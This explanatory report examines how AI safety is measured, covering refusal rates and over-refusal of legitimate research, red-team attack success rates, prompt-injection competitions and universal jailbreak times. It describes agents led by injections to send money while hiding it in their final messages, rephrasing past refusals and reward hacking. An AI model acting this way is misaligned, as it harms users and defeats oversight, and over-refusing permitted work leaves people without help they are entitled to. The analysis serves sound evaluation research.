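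The gap is a better measure than the refusal rate, but using it assumes that a model should refuse the most dangerous group of requests. Those requests all describe legitimate research, so a model that helps with them is not clearly wrong. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 requests that openly aimed at harm. Gemini refused 96% of those, and substituting them for the research requests raises Gemini's gap from 13 points to 92, close to Grok's 97.

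The rates also depend on details that the headline figure doesn't show. The paper uses two definitions of refusal. The first counts direct refusals and empty responses, and the second counts direct and evasive refusals. For GPT-5.4 Mini and the most dangerous targets, the first gives a rate of 31.0% and the second 42.1%. In a smaller test, the researchers varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. Refusal rates changed by 27 to 87 percentage points for the three models from outside Anthropic and by at most 7 for the two Anthropic models. Weidener and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's refusals come partly from a fixed filter around the model, in which case the rate measures the filter as well as the model.

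### From refusals to limited answers

Nine of the 18 leading models in RefusalBench refused fewer than half of the most dangerous requests and gave partial help with at least a tenth of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave partial help 64% of the time and full help 16%. Amazon Nova Pro gave full help 96% of the time. A yes-or-no refusal rate shows that both models rarely refuse but omits most of the difference between them.

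Some developers now train models to give limited answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. The paper begins with a weakness in OpenAI's older model o3, which was trained to judge the user's intent. o3 refused when a user asked how to set off a pyrotechnic material from a distance, but it answered in full when the user requested the same information in dry engineering terms, which gave no sign of bad intent.

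For GPT-5, OpenAI graded the answer instead. During training, each answer earned a reward:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A full set of dangerous instructions scores 0 for safety and earns nothing, however helpful it is. A curt refusal is safe but unhelpful, so it earns little. The model earns the most by helping as far as the rules allow, for example by describing in general terms how car thieves work or by declining and suggesting a safe alternative.

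To isolate the effect, OpenAI trained two otherwise matched models, one with each method. The new method made answers safer when the user's intent was unclear and about equally safe when it was plainly bad. Outside reviewers, who did not know which model was which, rated 90% of the new model's answers safe and 87% of the other's, and they found the new model's answers more helpful. OpenAI's automated grader also rated the potential harm as moderate or high in 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers on biological topics, compared with 42.7% of o3's. OpenAI designed the method, the tests and most of the graders, so these results need outside confirmation, and GPT-5 differs from o3 in many ways besides the training method.

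If OpenAI is right, a model can become safer while its refusal rate falls. Comparing the refusal rates of o3 and GPT-5 would then partly measure a change in policy. A more useful measure would be how often answers contain harmful material and how severe it is, which is roughly what OpenAI's graders assessed. That measure still covers only single answers, and a patient user might combine several limited ones into something harmful.

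### Weighting refusals by real requests

All of these rates are shares of test requests, and testers choose how many requests of each kind to include. Prevalence is the share of real use in which a given kind of request appears. Yu and colleagues, who reviewed the 210 safety benchmarks, propose combining the two:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The result estimates what share of all requests are harmful and get an answer. They took refusal rates from a 2024 benchmark and prevalence from WildChat, a collection of about a million real interactions with chatbots. For Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, the calculation runs as follows:

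| Kind of request | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Calibrated frequency | Answered, per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 | 11 |
| Hate or toxicity | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 0.00007 | 69 |
| Violence or extremism | 0.848 | 0.0079 | 0.0012 | 1,201 |
| Sexual content | 0.806 | 0.0593 | 0.0115 | 11,504 |

The refusal rates for violence and sexual content are only four percentage points apart, but the model answers almost ten times as many sexual requests as violent ones because users make many more of them.

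These inputs come from the paper's appendix. The table in the main text swaps the refusal rates and results for violence and sexual content, which reverses the finding. It gives violence a refusal rate of 0.806 and a result of 0.0115, and sexual content a refusal rate of 0.848 and a result of 0.0012. Those results don't match the table's own inputs, which multiply out to about 0.0015 for violence and 0.0090 for sexual content. The appendix shows that the prevalences are correct and that the other values are in the wrong rows. Anyone who relied on the main table would conclude that violence is the larger exposure by a factor of ten, when sexual content is.

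Yu and colleagues write that the weighting preserves the ranking of models. That is true within one category, but the ranking can change across several. Claude 3 Opus refused more of the benchmark's requests overall than Meta's small Llama 3 model (84% against 71%), but Llama refused more of the sexual requests. Opus would answer harmful requests in about 2.0% of all use and Llama in about 1.4%, adding up the four categories and assuming that they do not overlap.

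The formula's accuracy depends on its prevalence figures, and Yu and colleagues warn that WildChat's users may not be typical. The formula also assumes that real requests resemble the test requests. A request for a love scene may count towards the 5.93%, although the benchmark was probably designed to test more harmful requests.

The formula also leaves out severity. Violent or extremist answers are the greater risk after all if they do, on average, more than about ten times the harm of sexual ones. Yu and colleagues add a severity term in a longer version of the formula, but someone still has to estimate it.

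The formula also treats every request as a separate event. But a user who gets a refusal can rephrase, as o3's pyrotechnics answer shows, and repeated attempts make success more likely. For some harms one success is enough, yet if a model gave one person a working plan for a biological weapon, the calibrated frequency over a million requests would rise by only 0.000001.

### Severity and exploitation of software flaws

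Cybersecurity has gone further in tying one of its proxies to real-world events. Security teams cannot fix every known flaw in their software. To choose which to fix, many start with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores a flaw from 0 to 10 by how easily an attacker could exploit it and how much damage that could do. CVSS does not estimate whether anyone will exploit the flaw. Empirical Security's *EPSS* acknowledges that the CVSS documentation makes this clear, but many practitioners expect a high score to mean a likely attack.

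The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the missing probability: each day, it scores how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw within the next 30 days. The company Empirical Security generates the scores, and FIRST, an association of security response teams, publishes them. The developers fit a machine-learning model to records of past exploitation. According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), the model's inputs include the software's vendor, the flaw's age, words in its description, its CVSS details, mentions online and whether attack code is public.

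Each score covers a fixed period, so it can turn out to be wrong. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), written by the scores' developers, checks the scores from 1 December 2022 against attacks over the following 30 days. It measures coverage, the share of exploited flaws that a rule would have selected for fixing, and efficiency, the share of selected flaws that attackers went on to exploit.

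Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* applies these measures to about 239,000 flaws. A team that fixed every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more would fix about 121,000 (50.7%) and cover 74.6% of the exploited flaws, at an efficiency of about 6%. With EPSS, the team could get roughly the same coverage by fixing about 14,000 flaws (6%), at an efficiency of 47%. The comparison is a little unfair because CVSS's designers never meant it as a forecast, but it shows how much work a team can waste by treating severity as likelihood of exploitation.

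These figures come from the developer, which also sells an hourly version of the scores and does not share the underlying data or code. *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026) summarises another test of 28,377 flaws, in which selecting those with an EPSS probability above 8.8% caught just under half of the exploited ones. Coverage depends heavily on the threshold a team chooses.

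EPSS can also learn only from attacks that somebody detects. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) warns that this biases the scores towards flaws that often appear in detected attacks. The scores are particularly weak for new attacks. *FORGE* (2026) cites two studies in which flaws often had a low score, or none, when the US government added them to its list of flaws that attackers were known to use. Attackers' habits also change, and the third version lost a little accuracy over two years. The developers have since replaced it twice, most recently in June 2026.

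EPSS does not measure harm either, since an attack on an unused test server and an attack on a hospital's patient records both count as exploitation. But exploitation is a much closer proxy for harm than a severity score is, and the developers can check every month whether their forecasts came true.

### Data for an AI version

A refusal rate resembles a CVSS score because both describe a property of the software and leave out what people will do with it. An AI version of EPSS would forecast how often a type of request to a particular model will lead to confirmed misuse over the next month. To build one, researchers would need a shared catalogue of request types, similar to the public identifiers for published software flaws. They would also need logs of what people asked, how often they rephrased, and what the model gave them, including partial help. Developers hold those logs, and the prevalence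 figures that some of them publish cover only part of that information.

The hardest data to get would be about what happened after a conversation. EPSS depends on sensors in many networks that record attacks. Misuse of a chatbot usually takes place where the developer cannot see it, so someone would have to trace a fraud case or a piece of malware back to a conversation. To calculate a rate, they would also have to follow up a sample of conversations that led to no harm. Privacy law and users' reasonable objections would limit how much any developer could investigate. People who run open-weight models on their own computers leave no logs with the developer, and a user refused by one model may switch to one of these.

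Fraud and malware look like the best places to start, because both are common and leave evidence that banks, police and security companies already collect. A consortium of developers could share matches with them and test its forecasts against the following month's cases, as the EPSS developers do. This would not work for biological weapons, because there would be almost no cases on which to train a model of catastrophic misuse, whereas EPSS is trained on evidence of about 12,000 exploited flaws a month.

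## Red-team findings and attack success rates

People who want to misuse a model don't always stop at the first refusal, so developers also use red-teaming, in which testers keep trying. Its cyber counterpart is penetration testing. Testers who break into a client's network prove that it has a weakness, which the client can then fix. The client learns much less if they fail, because they may have lacked skill, run out of time, or been told not to test the payroll system. Herley's asymmetry applies even to a perfect team, since no number of failed attempts proves a network secure.

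Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6 show that a red team can miss a model's vulnerabilities by testing it in only one environment. According to VentureBeat, all 200 prompt injection attempts failed when the model worked in a restricted coding environment, but 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when it operated a computer through a graphical interface.

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six early exercises on models such as GPT-4 and Bing Chat and found that the choice of testers shaped the findings. Crowds of testers with limited time concentrated on harms that were easy to produce, so harder ones may have gone untested. Specialists had more time and looked at other risks. The organisers published examples of findings in only half of the exercises, and there was no standard for what to report. A US executive order on AI nevertheless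 mentioned red-teaming eight times. Feffer and colleagues argued that offering it as the answer to every risk came close to "security theater", meaning precautions that reassure people without protecting them. They accepted that companies may do useful red-teaming in private, but argued that the public descriptions were too vague to support a rule.

Testers now publish far more numbers than they used to. The most common is the attack success rate, the share of red-team attempts that produce the unwanted behaviour.

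### What the rate counts

Despite its name, the attack success rate often counts goals instead of attempts. A tester might have 100 goals, such as getting help with a phishing site, and make 50 attempts at each. Many studies count a goal as achieved if at least one of the 50 works.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions for comparing attack success rates: the rates have to measure the same thing, and each has to be a valid measurement of it. Red-teaming papers do something like comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. In one study that they examine, Huang and others reported that their own attack succeeded 89% of the time against a Llama 2 model and that a rival attack succeeded 31% of the time. But the rival attack got one response per goal, while the new attack got 392 and needed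 only one of them to succeed. The 58-point gap therefore doesn't show that the new attack is better, though it may be.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested how often repetition alone succeeds by sending 160 plain requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, with no attack. For 83% of the requests, at least one response was judged a success. In an earlier evaluation of 17 attack methods, the best scored 88% on that model, and many scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that some sophisticated attacks add little beyond repeating the request.

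The choice of requests also affects the success rate. One of those 160 supposedly harmful requests asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten fall under political activities, a category in which the earlier evaluation had reported success rates above 80% against OpenAI's models. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten against OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly break it in one case, was borderline in seven, and was clearly allowed in two. A high success rate on such requests mostly shows that the model answers permitted questions.

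### Who decides that an attack worked

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon et al., 2026) tested eight types of attack on three small open-weight models, with 50 requests for each model, and used three automated judges to score the results. One judge only checked that the response contained no stock refusal phrase. It gave one type of attack a success rate of 96.0%, the highest of the eight. A classifier trained on human preferences gave the same type 62.7%, and a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were gave it 2.7%, the lowest of the eight.

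The 96.0% is clearly too high as a measure of harmful answers, because 31 of the 50 responses the researchers read merely restated the request. But the third judge wasn't always the strictest. For another type of attack, the classifier counted no successes and the language model counted 37.3%. Nobody can say which judge was right about that attack unless people mark the individual responses.

Even a fairly accurate judge can distort a comparison. Let α be the true success rate, T the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and F the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the measured rate will be:

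measured rate = T × α + F × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two models have the same true success rate, 50%. The judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly, yet the average measured rate is 46% for the first model and 60% for the second. This happens if the judge recognises 76% of successful attacks on the first model and counts 16% of failed ones as successes, while the figures for the second are 90% and 30%. A buyer would conclude that the first model is safer.

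The second half of the formula matters most for well-defended models. Suppose attacks succeed 1% of the time, and the judge recognises 90% of successes but wrongly counts 3% of failures as successes. The measured rate will be about 3.9%, and more than three quarters of the reported successes will be false. Surveys of rare crimes have the same problem. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* therefore reports each judge's false-positive rate as well as its overall accuracy, but few published attack success rates come with a false-positive rate.

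*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six judges in this way, but a judge's error rate can also differ from one model to the next. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two judges often misclassified a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely did so with other models. The same researchers found that red-teaming studies seldom check for such differences.

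### How repetition raises the rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If attempts are independent, a 1% attack success rate per attempt rises to about 10% over 10 attempts and 63% over 100. A developer could therefore report 1% and a critic 63% for the same model, and both would be correct.

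Nguyen and colleagues found that attack success rates can vary widely with the number of attempts and the choice of judge. When they gave Llama 2 50 plain requests as a baseline, none succeeded according to any of the three judges. When they sent each request 100 times, half of the requests succeeded according to the language-model judge, and all of them succeeded according to the judge that looked for refusal phrases.

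The formula is only a rough guide to real tests, however. Results for four Claude models appear in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, in VentureBeat's report on Opus 4.6, and in Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, which quotes Anthropic's own figures. In each case, repetition helped the attacker less than the formula predicts:

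| Model | One attempt | Several attempts, measured | Several attempts, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% at 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% at 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% at 200 | almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

The most likely reason is that some scenarios are harder to break than others. Suppose half of the test scenarios are impossible to break and attempts on the other half succeed 2% of the time. The average success rate is 1%, but 100 attempts at each scenario will break only 43% of them, and no number of attempts will break more than half. Two models with the same one-attempt rate can therefore have very different rates at 100 attempts, so testers have to make 100 attempts to measure the 100-attempt rate.

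The outcome of one attempt can also depend on earlier attempts in ways that help the attacker. Testers learn from their failures, and once one of them finds something that works, others can copy it. Other factors hinder the attacker. A developer may ban an account after a few suspicious requests, which ends the series of attempts, and resending a prompt achieves nothing if the model always answers it the same way.

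Attack success rates measured at several different numbers of attempts are more informative than a single rate, but choosing the right number requires some idea of who is attacking, since a teenager may try five times while a criminal with a script can try thousands.

### Two public competitions

Gray Swan, the start-up behind the Frontier Hazard Tracker, also runs competitions in which anyone can attack AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one held in March and April 2025 and sponsored by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and several developers. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes and made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded.

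About 3.4% of attempts succeeded during the month of attacks. For the same month, the paper gives an overall rate of 12.7%, apparently because it divides by user sessions instead of attempts. It also gives a rate of 100%, because testers got every model to commit every type of violation at least once.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second competition, in which 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Testers broke Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini in all 37.

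In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent did something harmful and its final message gave no sign of it. Gemini did the harmful thing in about 16% of attempts, but its published rate was roughly half that because the rest failed the checks on its final message. A customer whose agent sends money to a stranger is harmed whether or not the message reveals it, though hidden attacks are worse because the victim cannot react.

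Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading the rates as measures of security in real use. Their attackers could see the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers usually lack this information. A few skilled people also accounted for a disproportionate share of the successes, so a few more of them in the competition could have raised the rates for every model.

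The comparison between models is more reliable. Most of the models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers, who did not know which model they were attacking, and the models' ranking stayed largely the same throughout. The organisers then ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. These attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time against Opus 4.5, which was again the hardest to break, and 45% of the time against Gemini, which now did better than at least two others. Few penetration tests allow this kind of check, because clients' networks usually differ and testers cannot rerun old attacks against a client's competitors.

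Comparisons between tests are much weaker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones in OpenAI's own tests. In Anthropic's figures, quoted by Schneier, attackers beat the same model 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The three rates don't contradict one another, because the tests differ in their attacks, scenarios and number of attempts. A buyer who compared OpenAI's 0.05% with Anthropic's 2.0% for Opus 5 would pick the wrong model on this measure, since attacks succeeded ten times as often against Sol as against Opus 5 on the same test.

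### The price of a new flaw

Penetration testers have a similar problem with counting. SensePost's *Incorporating cost into appsec metrics for organisations* (2011) argued that the number of vulnerabilities alone is not enough to describe an organisation's security. Stuart Schechter's *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (2002) had already proposed measuring a system's cost to break, defined as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a flaw in it.

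Schechter would measure the cost to break a product by offering rewards for working attacks. If a company offers $5,000 and somebody sells it an attack, the cost to break is at most $5,000, because a criminal could have bought the same attack at that price. To show that the cost is at least $5,000, the company has to offer that sum for every new flaw and fix each one until no more reports come in. It can start with a small reward and raise it slowly to avoid overpaying for easy flaws. The security company RSA offered up to $200,000 to anyone who could break the keys of its encryption system. Schechter thinks this reassured buyers that an attack would cost at least that much.

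A price is useful because a defender can compare it with what an attacker stands to gain. A system that costs at least $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief who wants money. Schechter adds in a footnote that this assumes the thief can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts.

AISI uses a version of this measure for AI models, counting the hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, which is one that works across a range of malicious requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says its testers have found one in every system they tested. A pass-or-fail test would therefore give every system the same result, but the time needed varies. An expert took 10 minutes to get answers about biological misuse from one leading model, using a weakness that was already public. The same task took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak on another model released six months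 later.

A British government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as "a roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations, but adds that protection varies across companies. The figure comes from two models and one kind of misuse, which is among those most heavily defended against. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work, Davies gives times of about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, and says open-weight models are 15 times easier to break than closed ones. AISI also says progress can look fast or very slow depending on which models and requests testers choose, so the 40-fold figure is a poor summary of the whole field.

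Developers also change their safeguards after a test. AISI took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the safeguards before that update.

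By Schechter's definition, hours like these give only an upper limit on the cost to break a system, because somebody else might be faster. A lower limit would need a bug bounty, a standing reward for anyone who reports a new flaw. The two competitions are a rough substitute. Their prizes work out to less than $3 per successful attack in 2025 and about $4.60 in 2026. These aren't true costs to break, because the organisers did not pay a fixed price for each success, many successes reused the same idea, and some people probably took part for fun. Still, the 2025 competition got more than 62,000 successful attacks for less than the top prize RSA had offered for a single one.

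A proper bounty would also be harder to run for AI, because Schechter's lower limit depends on fixing each reported flaw until the reports stop. A software company can usually fix a particular flaw, but when an AI developer trains a model to resist one attack, a slightly different attack may still work. Nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. At any modest reward, the reports might never stop, though that would still show that the cost to break is below the reward.

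### Does a higher cost mean less harm?

Safeguards probably prevent some misuse. Someone who would misuse a model on impulse will probably give up long before seven hours, and most people don't have the skills of AISI's testers. AISI also argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models give governments and companies time to prepare. The cost of building a model with a given ability keeps falling, so models with weaker safeguards will eventually offer the same help.

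But cost to break measures the first successful attack, and most harm could come from later ones. Once a weakness is public, the next attacker only has to look it up, as the 10-minute result shows. If one expert spends seven hours on a universal jailbreak and a thousand people use it, that is about 25 seconds of expert work per user. Schechter's footnote about the thief who strikes ten times matters much more for software that millions of people share.

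Attackers can also switch to another model. A fraudster gains nothing by spending five hours on a well-defended model if another one will write the same letter after 10 minutes, or without any jailbreak. In that case, the first developer's model becomes harder to break, but the number of frauds stays the same. When only the most capable models can answer a request, attackers may have no alternative, so making those models harder to break is more likely to prevent harm.

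The effort needed to find a jailbreak can also fall without any change in the system. *Failure got cheap*, a blog post by lucavauda, describes how an AI model found a software flaw that human reviewers had missed for 27 years, after about a thousand attempts that cost less than $20,000 in total. If AI makes jailbreaks easier to find in the same way, a time of seven hours to find one won't indicate the same level of protection from one year to the next.

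A successful jailbreak does not always help the attacker. AISI notes that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the answers may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. The number of hours needed to find a bypass measures the strength of the safeguards, but not how useful the resulting answers are to an attacker.

We can't determine from cybersecurity how much weight to give each of these points. Allodi infiltrated a Russian market for attack tools and wrote in *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (2018) that the factors behind attackers' economic decisions were still unclear and unquantified, 16 years after Schechter proposed measuring security by what an attack costs.

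Researchers could also use the fraud records needed for an AI version of EPSS to test whether making misuse take longer prevents harm. If it does, confirmed fraud cases per user should fall for a developer's model after the developer increases the time needed to get help with fraud from 10 minutes to several hours. A matching rise at its competitors would mean that the fraudsters had only switched models.

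## Developer scorecards and self-reported safety statistics

Developers publish many of the available figures on how easily people can break their models. Anthropic, for example, reported that attackers beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ten times as often as they beat its own Opus 5. The result may well be right, but Anthropic had a commercial interest in it. Buyers of security software have relied on similar figures from vendors for decades. They have also tried two alternatives, grades from outsiders and formal audits, and people working on AI safety are now trying both.

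### Vendors' figures, ratings and certificates

In 2009 the antivirus company McAfee announced that cybercrime might have cost businesses worldwide as much as $1 trillion the year before. President Obama repeated the figure in a speech that May. *Does Cybercrime Really Cost $1 Trillion?* (Maass and Rajagopalan, 2012) found the figure in McAfee's press release but not in the research report it announced. Academics who had worked on the report told Maass and Rajagopalan they were dismayed to see the figure.

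Companies such as BitSight and SecurityScorecard sell grades of other companies' defences, much as credit agencies grade borrowers. They base the grades on signs that anyone can see from outside, such as badly configured servers or infected computers that send spam. Insurers and customers use the grades to judge a company that won't let them inspect its network.

*Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (Liu, Sarabi and colleagues, 2015) tested whether signs of this kind predict breaches. The researchers collected 258 externally observable features of organisations' networks, and trained and tested a machine-learning model against more than 1,000 publicly reported incidents. The model flagged 90% of the organisations that suffered an incident and wrongly flagged 10% of the others.

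Few security attributes have such a strong tested link to an outcome, but this one is less useful to a buyer than it sounds. Suppose 2% of companies suffer a reported breach in a given year. Out of 10,000 companies, the model would flag 180 of the 200 that will have a breach, along with 980 of the 9,800 that won't. Only about one in six flagged companies would have a breach. An insurer could set prices on that basis, but a customer who dropped every flagged supplier would mostly drop suppliers that weren't going to have a breach.

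Auditors examine a company from the inside, and the company usually pays them. Large retailers that take card payments hire an assessor to certify that they meet the card industry's security standard. Target obtained its certificate in September 2013, and before Christmas criminals had stolen about 40 million card numbers from it. Ellen Richey, then Visa's chief enterprise risk officer, had said in 2009 that investigators had never found a breached company to be compliant at the time of the breach. If a breach always means the company wasn't compliant, no breach can count as evidence against the certificate. Herley found that evidence likewise cannot disprove claims that a precaution is necessary.

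### How the AI Safety Index reaches a grade

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI developers about twice a year. The latest edition of its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing.

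The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June, mostly from documents the companies had published, plus news reports, benchmark results and a 35-question survey. They gave it to seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Robert Trager of Oxford. Each expert graded the domains closest to their own field and could choose how to weight the indicators within a domain. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain and then averaged the six domain grades, on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0. It keeps the individual grades confidential.

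The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, gives the earlier scores for comparison:

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Latest grade | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D− | Yes |
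| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D− | No |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | F | No |

Letters and ranks exaggerate some of these differences. OpenAI lost 0.03 points and fell from a C+ to a C (one passage of the report still gives it a C+). Readers can't tell whether that drop is more than noise, because the panel gained a new member between the two editions and the individual grades are secret. In December, only 0.19 points separated fourth place from eighth. The gap between Anthropic and Mistral, however, is too large for any plausible disagreement among the experts to close.

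What the gap means depends on what the indicators measure. Of the 37, 17 grade documents, meaning what a company has published, signed or said:

| What the indicator grades | Indicators | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 17 | 46% | Whether the company publishes its whistleblowing policy |
| Attributes | 10 | 27% | The model's score on a safety benchmark |
| Activities | 9 | 24% | Whether the company runs a bug bounty |
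| Outcomes | 1 | 3% | The company's record of major safety incidents |

A few indicators could go in another row. For instance, this count treats a company's legal structure as an attribute and its military contracts as an activity. But moving them would not add to the last row, and even the single outcome indicator partly reflects how the company responded to its incidents. If the experts weighted the nine indicators of current harms equally, the outcome indicator would determine less than 2% of a company's overall grade. They seem to have given it more weight than that. The institute reports that documented harms lowered the grades of companies with good benchmark scores, and xAI failed the current harms domain after reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of children.

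The institute describes that domain as covering "demonstrated safety outcomes", yet seven of its nine indicators are attributes, four of them benchmark scores. The institute acknowledges that benchmarks understate harm and quotes one of its own experts saying so. Even developers may struggle to find outcome data. According to the institute, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asked about the company's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system.

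Grading documents is still a sensible way to check promises. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold, which it could learn only by comparing versions of their policies. For extinction and similar catastrophes, there are no outcomes to count, so plans and defences are almost all anyone can grade. No company got more than a D+ for existential safety. Grading documents is a problem for harms that already happen, because the grade can be used in place of a count of injuries.

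The index also has the weakness of rewarding companies for disclosure. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the grades rest largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures. The five companies that answered the survey all ranked above the four that did not. Answering is itself one of the 37 indicators, and the answers supply evidence for others. xAI failed to respond for the first time, and its score fell by almost half. It may have become less safe, disclosed less, or both. The institute acknowledges that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and the lowest-ranked companies' governance grades were based largely on missing evidence.

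### Scorecards for policies and disclosure

SaferAI, a research non-profit, rates only the safety frameworks that developers publish. Its criteria cover how a framework handles four steps: identifying risks, setting measurable limits for them, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible. A company with an excellent policy could therefore earn a high rating even if its engineers ignored that policy. In SaferAI's July 2025 ratings, which it has since updated, Anthropic led with 35%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, Meta with 22%, Google DeepMind with 20% and xAI with 18%.

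The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers from Stanford and other universities, scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose, such as the wages they pay the people who label their data. It is not presented as a measure of safety. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

Part of the fall comes from changes in who and what the researchers scored. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers revised the indicators and made several stricter. They also scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time, and those four averaged about 22 points. The nine developers in both editions averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a drop of six points instead of 18. Among those nine, IBM rose from 64 to 95 while, as Stanford HAI's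 *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports, Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. Excluding IBM, they fell by about 11 points on average. Some companies clearly became more secretive, but nobody can say how much of the drop the stricter indicators caused.

The earlier rise is just as hard to interpret. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) put the average for 2023 at 37 and used the same 100 indicators for 2024. But the researchers searched for public information themselves in 2023. In 2024 they let developers submit it, and they scored 14 developers instead of ten.

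The most useful finding is that companies disclose least about their training data, the computing power used in training, and how people use the models and with what effect. To calculate a harm rate, a safety researcher needs data on effects for the numerator and on use for the denominator.

### Do the scorecards agree?

If several scorecards ranked companies in the same order for independent reasons, their agreement would be some evidence that they measure something real. Eight companies appear in both the latest AI Safety Index and the 2025 transparency index. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) gives xAI's transparency score, and the blog post *Do know about the AI transparency index?* gives DeepSeek's and Alibaba's.

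| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Transparency index, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 46 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 35 |
| Google | 2.01 | 41 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 31 |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | 26 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 14 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 32 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 18 |

The safety and transparency rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.79, mostly because both place Anthropic, OpenAI and Google above the other five developers. Among those five, the correlation is only 0.20, and DeepSeek ranks second-last on safety but first on transparency.

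SaferAI's 2025 ratings match the AI Safety Index even more closely. Both rank the five companies SaferAI rated in the same order, except that Meta and Google DeepMind swap places. This agreement is partly built in, because the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators for its own safety-frameworks domain and also received SaferAI's underlying evidence. All three scorecards also favour companies that publish a lot, so they could agree perfectly and still give a buyer no information about harm.

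A single company grade, such as Google's C, also hides differences between that company's models. iAfrica reported that in Gray Swan's tests, Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted prompt injection better than any other model, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, while Gemini 3.8 Flash was among the worst for reward hacking.

### The system card for Claude Opus 5.5

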